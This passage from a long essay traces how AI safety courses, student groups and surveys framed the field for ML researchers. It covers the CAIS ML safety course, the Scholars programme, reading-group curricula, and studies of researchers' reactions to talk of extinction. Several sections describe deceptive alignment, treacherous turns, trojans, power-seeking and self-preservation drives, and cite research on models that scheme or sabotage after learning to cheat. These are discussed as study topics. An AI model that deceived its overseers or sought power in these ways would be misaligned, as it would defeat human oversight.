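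| Hazard analysis | Breaking risk into components; accident models; black swans (extreme, unprecedented events) | None |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | Adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; emergent behaviour | Anomaly detection; trojan detection |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (forthcoming); machine ethics | Finding inconsistencies in models trained on ethics |
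| Systemic safety | Better decisions; cyberdefence; cooperation between AI systems | None |
| Existential risk | Overview; possible hazards; balancing safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution (forthcoming); review | None |

The course left its main discussion of existential risk until the end, though the opening lecture included an overview of possible existential hazards. CAIS described this order as typical of a course on a special topic, which ends with the wider importance of what students have learned. The last part gave several arguments for why AI might pose an existential risk and covered treacherous turns, deceptive alignment and other ways a catastrophe might happen. It ended with a written reflection in which CAIS encouraged students to judge the arguments for themselves.

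In between, the older fears appear mainly as reasons for learning a technique. CAIS told students that seeing inside a model might help people detect deception, and that trojans were interesting mainly because the work might produce ways of detecting treacherous turns. It even connected treacherous turns to certified robustness, a method that gives mathematical guarantees about a network's behaviour. A typical certificate for a classifier f and an input x states that

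f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

so the answer cannot change for any input within a distance r of x. CAIS suggested that this line of work might one day guarantee that a model would not take a treacherous turn "in certain situations". The qualification is important, since a system waiting for its chance would probably act in circumstances very unlike the tested ones, far outside any such radius.

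CAIS postponed the lecture on power aversion to the autumn because there was very little experimental ML research to teach, and in January 2023 the lecture still had slides but no recording. The only other lecture missing at launch was on mesa-optimization, another name for inner optimization. These were the two forum concepts that the 2021 agenda had covered most thinly. CAIS had said it would leave out areas that did not yet have an experimental side, which is enough to explain the gap. But a student who worked through the course that August would have learned to build a trojan detector and heard about power-seeking only in passing.

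### The course beside AGI Safety Fundamentals

The obvious alternative was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which CAIS itself recommended as the best conceptual overview of the field. Participants prepared for about two hours each week, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. They needed no background in ML and wrote no programs. The table compares Ngo's curriculum of late 2022 with the eight-week version of the CAIS course that ran online in 2023.

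| Week | Introduction to ML Safety | AGI Safety Fundamentals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction and deep learning review | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Hazard analysis | Goals and misalignment, including power-seeking |
| 3 | Robustness | How misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, including deception |
| 4 | Anomaly detection and uncertainty | Learning from humans |
| 5 | Transparency, trojans and emergent behaviour | Splitting up tasks so that people can supervise them |
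| 6 | Honesty and machine ethics | Interpretability |
| 7 | Systemic safety | Agent foundations, governance and careers |
| 8 | Existential risk | Projects |

Ngo's participants read about power-seeking in the second week, in the chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on instrumental convergence, and covered deception in the third. The CAIS course covered both in its fifth week. It taught deception alongside transparency and trojans, and power-seeking in a short passage on instrumental convergence in the lecture on emergent behaviour. Ngo asked participants what might make deceptive behaviour in training likely or unlikely, and whether Bostrom had missed any of the goals that most agents would share, which are both questions about whether the fear is justified. In the CAIS programming assignments, students had to build something that would help if the fear was justified.

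The order matters most for people who leave early. Someone who left after three weeks of Ngo's course would know why some people expect a catastrophe but would not yet have studied any method of preventing one. A student who left the CAIS course at the same point would know how to attack and defend an image classifier, and might remember the existential hazards from the first lecture. In 2023 CAIS gave students some choice over this. For the second week, they could read either an essay by Ajeya Cotra arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover, or a technical paper on how to mislead programs that answer questions about a text.

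Still, the two courses were connected. Ngo's, the best-known alignment course, used Steinhardt's essay *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* as its main reading on deception. Ngo took from it the idea that misaligned AGIs will deceive people during training. Steinhardt had co-authored the 2021 agenda and was writing openly about deceptive models within months of it. The agenda itself was only optional reading that week, along with Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper on X-risk analysis.

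### The Machine Learning Safety Scholars

The first students to take the CAIS course were in Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a summer programme that began before the course's public launch. Woodside, who managed the programme, published a frank retrospective. More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, mostly undergraduates. Sixty-three graduated and 41 dropped out. CAIS paid $4,500 to those who finished, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. The money came from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

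Scholars spent two weeks on general machine learning, three on deep learning and three on ML safety before starting a project. Almost half of the graduates reported working more than 30 hours a week. Some dropouts had thought the organisers were exaggerating when they asked for 30 to 40. Thirteen of the dropouts gave personal, family or health reasons, twelve wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight had plagiarised. Women were far more likely than men to drop out. Woodside regretted not following up more actively with students who were falling behind.

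All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey, which CAIS required before paying their final stipends. Forty-four said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend, and five said money was their main reason for joining.

The 44 make up 70% of those who answered, but Woodside pointed out that surveying only graduates biases the results towards people who liked the programme. If none of the 41 dropouts had come to see AI safety as more important, the share of all participants would be 42%. The true figure is probably between the two, since people can leave for family reasons and still have changed their minds.

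A larger problem is that 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety when they arrived. 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed Ngo's course or a similar reading group. CAIS had advertised on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and through effective altruism groups. It tried out the lectures mostly on students who were open to the idea of existential risk, although it had designed them for ML researchers who might not be.

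The Scholars also met the material in a different order from the one Hendrycks had chosen for those researchers. The curriculum in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* assigns a series of essays by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky on the long-term stakes in the fourth week, and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in the fifth. The lectures on ML safety did not start until the sixth week.

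In the discussion questions on Carlsmith, scholars had to analyse the claims that deep learning cannot be deceptive or power-seeking because it is only matrix multiplication and some nonlinear functions, and that power-seeking is just an anthropomorphism. Another question quoted Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. Scholars considered this limit of the wet-floor comparison a week before the lecture on breaking down risk.

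They also spent two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three, Woodside estimated, because deep learning had taken so long. The survey therefore cannot show whether the 44 changed their minds because of Hendrycks's lectures, Carlsmith's argument, the outside speakers or a summer among people who cared about the subject. It does show that students in a programme called "ML safety" could spend much of their time on power-seeking and extinction. Woodside regretted that the programme had not included more of the arguments against AI risk, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace.

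### An engineer's review

An engineer in the oil and gas industry wrote one of the most detailed public reviews, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, after working through the videos alone. The reviewer had some professional experience in engineering safety but none in ML, and liked that the course tried to treat AI as another dangerous system that needs several layers of protection. Woodside read a draft, and the published version includes his replies.

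The reviewer first complained that the parts of the course did not fit together. The boundary between robustness and alignment seemed fuzzy, because a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to use might already count as aligned, unless someone had set the wrong goals. One lecture presented STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents, as an improvement on simpler models, but the reviewer could not find it applied anywhere else in the course. Cyberdefence also seemed like a different subject, about criminals taking over models rather than models with bad aims. Woodside answered that thieves could steal a model from a careful developer and use it recklessly.

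The reviewer also questioned whether the methods would scale, since many of the examples involved image classifiers, and doubted that rotating pictures to train a better classifier would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought such work could show what robustness in general would require. The reviewer suspected, too, that making classifiers robust simply made them more capable. Woodside's position was stronger on this point, because robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

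The most serious objection was about deception. The course had used trojans to introduce deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goals temporarily plays along with its overseers. The reviewer quoted three conditions for deceptive alignment from Hubinger and colleagues: the model must care about what happens after training has changed it, understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. A planted trojan needs none of these. Woodside replied that a planted instruction to do a particular thing in a particular situation is "perhaps similar to a treacherous turn", and that detecting one might help with detecting the other. The reply did not explain how a model would become deceptive, which the reviewer had wanted to learn.

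The chapter on existential risk also disappointed the reviewer. It recapped earlier lectures and reported famous people's opinions on AI risk, but did not explain in detail how current systems might lead to a catastrophe or how the course's methods would prevent one. Woodside said the section was unfinished.

A commenter offered another explanation. Some of the course's audience already worried about existential risk, but others were interested only in the technical content, and too much emphasis on extinction might put them off or make them less likely to recommend the course. The Pragmatic AI Safety series had full explanations for anyone who wanted them. The reviewer replied that it might then be better to remove the chapter, since quoting famous people without engaging with the arguments was worse than saying nothing.

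Both had a point. Students who have finished six parts of a technical course are unlikely to be put off by the seventh, so the commenter's worry is a reason to cover extinction late, but not to treat it lightly. Sceptical ML students would also be the least impressed by a list of celebrities. The commenter had heard that Hendrycks planned to add more direct arguments, and CAIS later included a lecture on selection pressures and why competition might favour AI systems over people.

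### From the autumn of 2022 to the textbook

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) next ran the course as an eight-week programme from 26 September 2022. It asked participants for at least five hours a week and offered $1,000 to those who finished and could legally work in the US. An introductory track covered the debate over existential risk alongside the research, and an advanced track was for people who already understood that debate. Neither track was for people who wanted only the technical content, although the commenter had counted such people as half the audience.

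The role of universities in the course is hard to trace. The organisers had said in the summer that they would run a version at some universities, and that students could meet in person if someone led a section locally. CAIS offered these facilitators about $30 an hour and suggested Ngo's course as sufficient background in AI safety. But neither the autumn announcement nor the one for the following spring, *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, names a university or student group. The spring announcement said only that some universities might offer sections. By then CAIS had halved the stipend to $500. It held another virtual run that summer, according to *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) counted two online cohorts and about 100 students, researchers and engineers, a small start compared with Hendrycks's hope of moving a third of a whole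 research field.

It is also unclear whether students went on to publish. Woodside wrote that the real test would be what the Scholars were doing later, and planned to survey them in the spring of 2023. CAIS's later evaluation, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, relied on estimates of future careers instead of a count of papers. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, done now, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the analysts calculated

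QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

over a 60-year career. Here s is the value of the person's likely job compared with a research scientist's, and a is the person's ability. Inside the integral are hours of research (h), relevance to safety (r), productivity (p), a discount for later work (d) and the chance of still being in AI (q). They calculated this once with the programme and once without it, and counted the difference as the benefit.

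The Scholars programme did badly on this measure. The analysts estimated that it produced 6.4 QARYs at a cost of $330,000, or 19 per million dollars. They expected 140 per million from a well-funded student group at a top university and 340 from stipends for undergraduates with a research placement. The biggest reason for the low score was that the programme changed the relevance of participants' later research relatively little. This fits Woodside's figure of 90% with previous contact, since someone already interested in AI safety might have worked on it anyway.

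The totals depend heavily on the analysts' assumptions. They discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, so a career running from year 2 to year 60 counts as about 2.9 years of work instead of 58, before any other adjustment. They also admitted that most of their assumptions were second-hand guesses after "a short moment of thought". The ranking of the programmes is more reliable, because the discount mostly affected them all alike. CAIS had by then discontinued the Scholars programme and expected its replacement, Introduction to ML Safety, to be better value. These estimates are not evidence for or against any student having published a safety paper because of either programme.

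CAIS then turned to a broader audience. In 2024 it published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which draws on economics and philosophy as well as safety engineering. The title does not mention ML, and most of the ML content was dropped. *CAIS Field Building* describes the book and its online course as a non-technical introduction to how AI systems work and why many experts fear that further advances could pose severe risks to society. CAIS reported 240 participants in the course in 2024 and was advertising more than 1,000 by late 2026. Its website, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, also offers an "Introduction to AI Safety" with the online education company Coursera, which covers malicious use, competitive pressures, loss of control and ways of governing AI.

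In 2022 CAIS used a technical course to interest ML students in existential risk. The textbook starts with the risks and leaves out much of the technical training, so it can reach far more people but does less to turn them into the researchers Hendrycks had wanted. The simplest explanation for the new title is that "ML safety" no longer described what CAIS was teaching. CAIS did not present the change as a retreat from that label.

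### What student groups teach now

The student groups also say "AI safety", but for different reasons, and they have kept much more of the alignment forums' vocabulary. Brown University's group, BAIST (2024), offered an eight-week programme on alignment and the "catastrophic risks posed by advanced misaligned AI". The group apparently saw no need to wait until the last week to mention catastrophe, and it told applicants the programme was a first step towards a career in technical research.

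The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publishes its curriculum in more detail. The spring 2026 version, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with the basics of machine learning and the direction of AI progress. It then covers outer alignment, or how people specify the wrong goal, followed by inner alignment, or how a model acquires a different goal from the one specified. Deception is taught in the third week, as part of inner alignment. The next topic, threat models, includes power-seeking, instrumental convergence, bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. The summer version, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), keeps this order. Both versions resemble Ngo's curriculum more than Hendrycks's in name and sequence, though bioterrorism and cyberwarfare belong to the wider idea of safety that the Berkeley agenda had promoted.

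Courses for university credit also use the plain label "AI safety". Harvard's CS 2881, which MIT students could also take in autumn 2025, is called "AI Safety". Its instructor wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that there is a significant chance AI will change the world profoundly. A 2024 Stanford course on AI safety covered human preferences, robustness and interpretability, and included a lecture billed as a look at present needs "beyond the hype".

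The MIT group's reading list shows how much the evidence had changed since the first Scholars, though three or four groups and courses at famous universities cannot represent what students learn everywhere. Steinhardt's 2022 essay is still a recommended reading in Week 3. Students in 2022 had to take the deceptive model it describes largely as a prediction, but in 2026 they could read the essay alongside experimental reports from AI laboratories and safety organisations. These include Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* and a 2025 Anthropic paper on how models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can go on to commit sabotage.

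## How machine-learning researchers reacted to each vocabulary

Unlike most students who join AI safety groups, the established ML researchers Hendrycks's plan depended on had not already decided that the subject might be worth their time. In his experience, they would stop listening if a paper opened with AGI or extinction. Others have since tested this belief by giving ML researchers readings, interviewing them and surveying thousands of them. They found that many researchers do dislike openings about extinction, but found little evidence that vocabulary alone decided whether researchers took the risks seriously.

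### Eight introductions to AI safety

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They asked roughly 28 randomly selected researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR 2021 to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety, most of which took half an hour or less. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Everyone received the material in the same order.

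Gates and Burns summarised the scores as rankings. In the table, 1 is the highest rank and a range marks a tie.

| Introduction | Place in the order | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" (four posts) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | 6 | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
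| John Schulman, "Frequent Arguments About Alignment" | 7 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, "Current Work in AI Alignment" (talk) | 5 | 6–7 | – | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning" | 4 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | 3 | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

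On the liking scale, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4. One reader of the study calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally. The calculation treated the scores as coming from two separate groups, although the same people gave both. The gap is therefore weak evidence that researchers preferred Steinhardt's posts. Carlsmith's talk came last or joint last on every scale, which is harder to explain by chance.

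In written comments, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears or existential risk. Gates and Burns noted that the three lowest-ranked introductions were popular with effective altruists, and concluded that the field needed more technical material written by ML researchers for ML researchers.

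Hendrycks had argued something similar a year earlier. Two of his co-authors on the 2021 agenda, Steinhardt and Schulman, wrote introductions that did fairly well, but the agenda itself was not among the eight. Nobody knew the answer when a commenter asked how it would have done.

### Wording, content or author

Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's posts because they make fewer contentious claims. Steinhardt argues mainly that AI systems can change qualitatively as they get larger, which few people in ML would dispute. The posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. Several commenters pointed this out, and one guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. The pilot didn't measure whether anyone had become more worried about AI, so researchers could have preferred an essay on some other subject.

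Someone who complains about a focus on existential risk is objecting to the subject, so a change of wording won't help unless it also hides or removes the subject.

This objection is slightly overstated. The last of Steinhardt's four posts was "ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes", which Ngo's course used as its main reading on deception. The most popular introduction therefore did present researchers with the possibility of a model that deceives people during training, but it left out how such a model could lead to human extinction.

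Gates's talk is better evidence that researchers will listen to the whole argument, because it spent 48 minutes on alignment and existential risk and still came second. The talk was about interviews with ML researchers, so participants heard their colleagues' objections and replies to them, and results instead of a thought experiment. However, they knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them. Gates thought this made little difference, since they seemed happy to criticise.

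The participants also knew who had written everything else. One commenter suspected that people call an argument "speculative" or "philosophical" if they don't respect its author, but would call the same argument deep if it came from someone they respect. The commenter suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money or the access to researchers to run such a test.

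A better experiment would keep the argument the same and change the words. A writer would take one claim, such as that a capable model might behave well in training and pursue a different aim afterwards. They would explain it once in forum vocabulary, with treacherous turns and thought experiments, and once in ML vocabulary, with training data and measured failures. Each version would have two forms, one that follows the argument to extinction and one that stops at an expensive accident. Each researcher would read one of the four texts, chosen at random and without an author's name.

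Let M and F be the average scores for the ML and forum wording, with the subscript 1 for texts that mention extinction and 0 for texts that don't. Then

effect of ML wording = ½[(M₁ − F₁) + (M₀ − F₀)]

effect of mentioning extinction = ½[(M₁ − M₀) + (F₁ − F₀)]

Hendrycks and his co-authors could have discussed extinction in their introduction, in the language of ML, if wording mattered a great deal to researchers and the mention of extinction hardly at all. But if extinction itself put researchers off, they had a reason to leave it out whatever vocabulary they used.

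Such a study would need about 400 readers, fourteen times as many as Gates and Burns had in the pilot, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points. This estimate uses the standard deviation of the scores for Steinhardt and Gates, which was about 1.1 points. Researchers would need to ask readers what they believed as well as what they liked, and check some months later what they had done. Even then, they could not test some arguments by rewording them, because replacing a treacherous turn with a backdoor changes the claim as well as the words.

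*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came somewhat closer to this design. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings: Russell's essay from the pilot, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading.

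The experts found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts also differed in content, author and tone, as the pilot's had. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the pilot's rankings as a measure of persuasion, because the essay the experts liked best did not noticeably change what they thought.

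### What happened in conversation

Gates's talk drew on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. All but five had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented the argument for instrumental convergence in plain English, without naming it or softening it. Participants had to respond to the claim that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down, and that this would be dangerous.

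The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether the claim was right, and on a similar claim about alignment. Those who disagreed often said that nobody would design a system's goals that way, or that people would be watching and would step in. Seventeen said they worried more about misuse. 76% had heard of "AI safety", compared with 41% for "AI alignment".

Gates contacted the participants again five or six months later. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are good results for a subject that supposedly made researchers stop listening. But participants were reporting to the people who had interviewed them, and a "lasting effect" need not mean greater concern. They had also agreed to be interviewed, and an interviewer can answer objections on the spot, which isn't possible in the introduction to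 a paper.

The interviews give more evidence that researchers needed concrete problems than that they needed new vocabulary. Of the 55 participants who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The true level of interest was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. The twelve problems in the 2021 agenda would have met part of the need for concrete problems.

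Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, reached conclusions closer to Hendrycks's. Hobbhahn, a PhD student at Tübingen, had between 100 and 200 conversations, many at poster sessions and most with other PhD students. People were more open than Hobbhahn had expected, but they took the subject less seriously if the conversation began with existential risk. Opening with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to interpret a model, worked better. Academics also tended to ignore blog posts but read papers, even ones that had not been peer-reviewed. The 2021 agenda was one of the three texts that Hobbhahn found especially useful to send them.

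This is some of the best evidence that the agenda worked, but it supports a narrower rule than the agenda's authors followed. Hobbhahn advised against starting with extinction but not against discussing it, and many of the conversations reached the subject after about half an hour. A paper can also introduce extinction later.

Hobbhahn also thought the name mattered less than expected. One reader suggested renaming the field "AGI safety", worried that academics would keep confusing AI safety with fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI if nobody mentioned existential risk. Hobbhahn answered that AGI safety, AI safety and ML safety all seemed to work about equally well, and that the arguments mattered more. Hobbhahn had often met this confusion but found that it usually took little time to clear up.

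Changing what researchers worked on was much harder. Even academics who agreed that the problem was very large seldom changed their research, and many looked for a way to describe their existing topic as safety. Hobbhahn found this understandable, since PhD students have to publish and safety was a risky field to publish in. The few professors in the sample tended to be the most dismissive, perhaps because they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing.

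Researchers' expectations about AI may have mattered more than vocabulary. Hobbhahn noticed that people took safety more seriously if they thought AI would soon transform the world than if they thought it was another passing fashion. In Gates's interviews, most of those who accepted the arguments about danger also believed that AGI would arrive one day. Neither pattern proves which belief came first. If expectations did matter more, that would explain why Hobbhahn found the conversations easier each year, as models became good enough for people to picture the danger, though Hobbhahn had also become more practised and more senior.

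### Whether the field was hostile

Hendrycks and Woodside claimed that "safety" and "value alignment" were toxic words in ML. A reader disputed this, citing the 2016 survey in which NeurIPS and ICML authors were asked whether an argument in Russell's essay pointed at an important problem. Russell warns that with a very capable AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The reader thought the answers looked too favourable to come from a hostile field.

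Woodside replied that surveys do not always show how people feel about a research area or the people in it. He added that calling a problem important is different from thinking anyone should work on it now. In 2016, more than 60% of respondents had rated Russell's problem a low priority for the present.

The distinction between importance and urgency reappeared in 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the same questions to authors from six leading AI venues. The questions were part of a survey with 2,778 respondents, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This time 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

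Woodside's remark about feelings is difficult to assess, because if favourable answers don't count when people may feel otherwise, no survey could show that the field was friendly. But there are other signs of how people felt. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in one round of the survey and refused to take part, objecting that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. This is the reaction Hendrycks wanted to avoid.

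Surveys may also overstate concern if annoyed researchers refuse to answer, as Dietterich did. Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, argues in its *FAQ* that this effect must be small. The invitation described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, and about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. The median was the same among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction.

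A 2022 survey of computational linguists, cited by Grace and colleagues, also suggests that the field was more divided than hostile. In it, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A paper that opened with such a catastrophe would have lost some readers, but many others would already have found it plausible.

### What happened when surveys changed their wording

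Some survey researchers have compared different wordings, mostly to check that their results were sound. These comparisons come closer to testing Hendrycks's premise than most of the outreach does.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML in autumn 2019. They defined AI safety broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, which is close to the 2021 agenda's definition. 68% of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016, when the survey used a narrower definition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the new definition might explain some of the increase.

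A broader definition of safety research cannot explain most of the support for it. In their 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues used their own, narrower definition, which covered only work aimed mainly at reducing risk rather than improving what AI can do. Support was still 68% and 70%. In 2023 they also gave a random half of respondents an additional example of safety research, about bias in AI systems. Bias was a respectable academic subject, so the example should have raised support if familiar topics made researchers more willing to back safety research, but it had no effect.

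This experiment was limited, since it added only one example to a list of four and measured what people said they wanted society to do, not what they would work on. It also took place about a year after the release of ChatGPT, when people may have needed less persuading to accept the word "safety" than in 2021. But it is one of the few cases in which someone randomly varied the presentation and kept everything else the same, and it does not support the idea that a more familiar framing persuades people.

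Zhang and colleagues' respondents did react differently to the two vocabularies in another part of the survey. They rated preventing failures of critical AI systems among the five most important problems for companies and governments to manage, slightly higher than the American public did. They rated "value alignment" significantly lower than the public did, although the survey defined it mildly, as keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The lower rating fits Hendrycks's view of the phrase. It may also mean that ML researchers, unlike the public, associated the phrase with a particular research programme and had a low opinion of it.

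Grace and colleagues tried three versions of their question about extinction, again assigning them at random. The table gives the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more.

| What the question asked about | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or a similar loss of power | 47% |
| The same outcome, because people could not control advanced AI | 51% |
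| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 41% |

The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The gap is small enough to be chance, but respondents clearly weren't calculating carefully. Still, their answers were similar enough to show that a large minority of ML authors did not consider extinction absurd, whichever of the three questions they saw.

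An open-ended question gives a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey in the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 AI researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control, while 5% named hype. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

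O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction imposes the questioner's own concerns on them. They are partly right, since few researchers would have given a number unprompted. But the two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity in the distant future and still worry most about fake news. Answers to the open question show which concerns researchers raise unprompted, which is useful for deciding how to open a paper, but they don't show which concerns researchers would reject after hearing an argument for them.

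The survey organisers also dispute each other's methods. AI Impacts puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. People with strong views about AI may be more likely to answer either survey.

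Like Gates and Hobbhahn, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers' views on AI risk were connected to their expectations about AI. Of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

By 2025 some of the forum vocabulary caused little discomfort, at least among people who worked on the subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. All but two would discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Field and colleagues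 invited 182 researchers, many because they had published on related topics, and found ten of the 25 through personal networks or recommendations, so the sample leans towards people who already took the idea seriously.

### Concern without the terms

Field's 2025 survey covered both AI safety concepts and catastrophic risks. Most of the 111 experts who responded were academics, and Field found most of the invitees through NeurIPS papers. About one in ten people who received an email replied. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

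The second figure needs correcting. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so more than 21% had come across the term. The 78% figure is 77% in the detailed results, a minor difference. The alignment problem was more familiar, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

The high level of agreement is also weaker evidence of concern than it seems, because Field's statement did not define "catastrophic risks". 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. "Catastrophic" can also cover events far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The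 experts gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of causing an outcome on that scale by 2030 if nothing changed, but a person could accept those estimates and still think human extinction very unlikely.

More people accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence than knew its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge on their own in sufficiently advanced AI. This favours Hendrycks's approach, since it suggests that authors could discuss the fear with ML researchers without first teaching them the forum term. But researchers may find power-seeking harder to accept than self-preservation. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less than 50% likely.

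Field concludes instead that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew less about the concepts did tend to be less worried. Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it better. However, knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking catastrophic risks overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. Teaching ML researchers the older vocabulary would help them find the literature, but Field's reading test gives little reason to expect that a short introduction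 would make them more concerned.

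## Deception, power-seeking and extinction after 2022

Few of the experts in Field's survey knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but NeurIPS had accepted a paper on the idea in 2021, the year of the Berkeley agenda. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cited Omohundro and Bostrom and stated that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans". Two of its five authors, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, worked at UC Berkeley. The final version of the agenda cited the paper but gave power-seeking one sentence. Hendrycks and his co-authors were evidently more cautious about the term than NeurIPS referees required, at least for arguments backed by a proof.

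### Why most goals favour more options

Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power and others who thought this fear projected human instincts onto machines. Their paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal.

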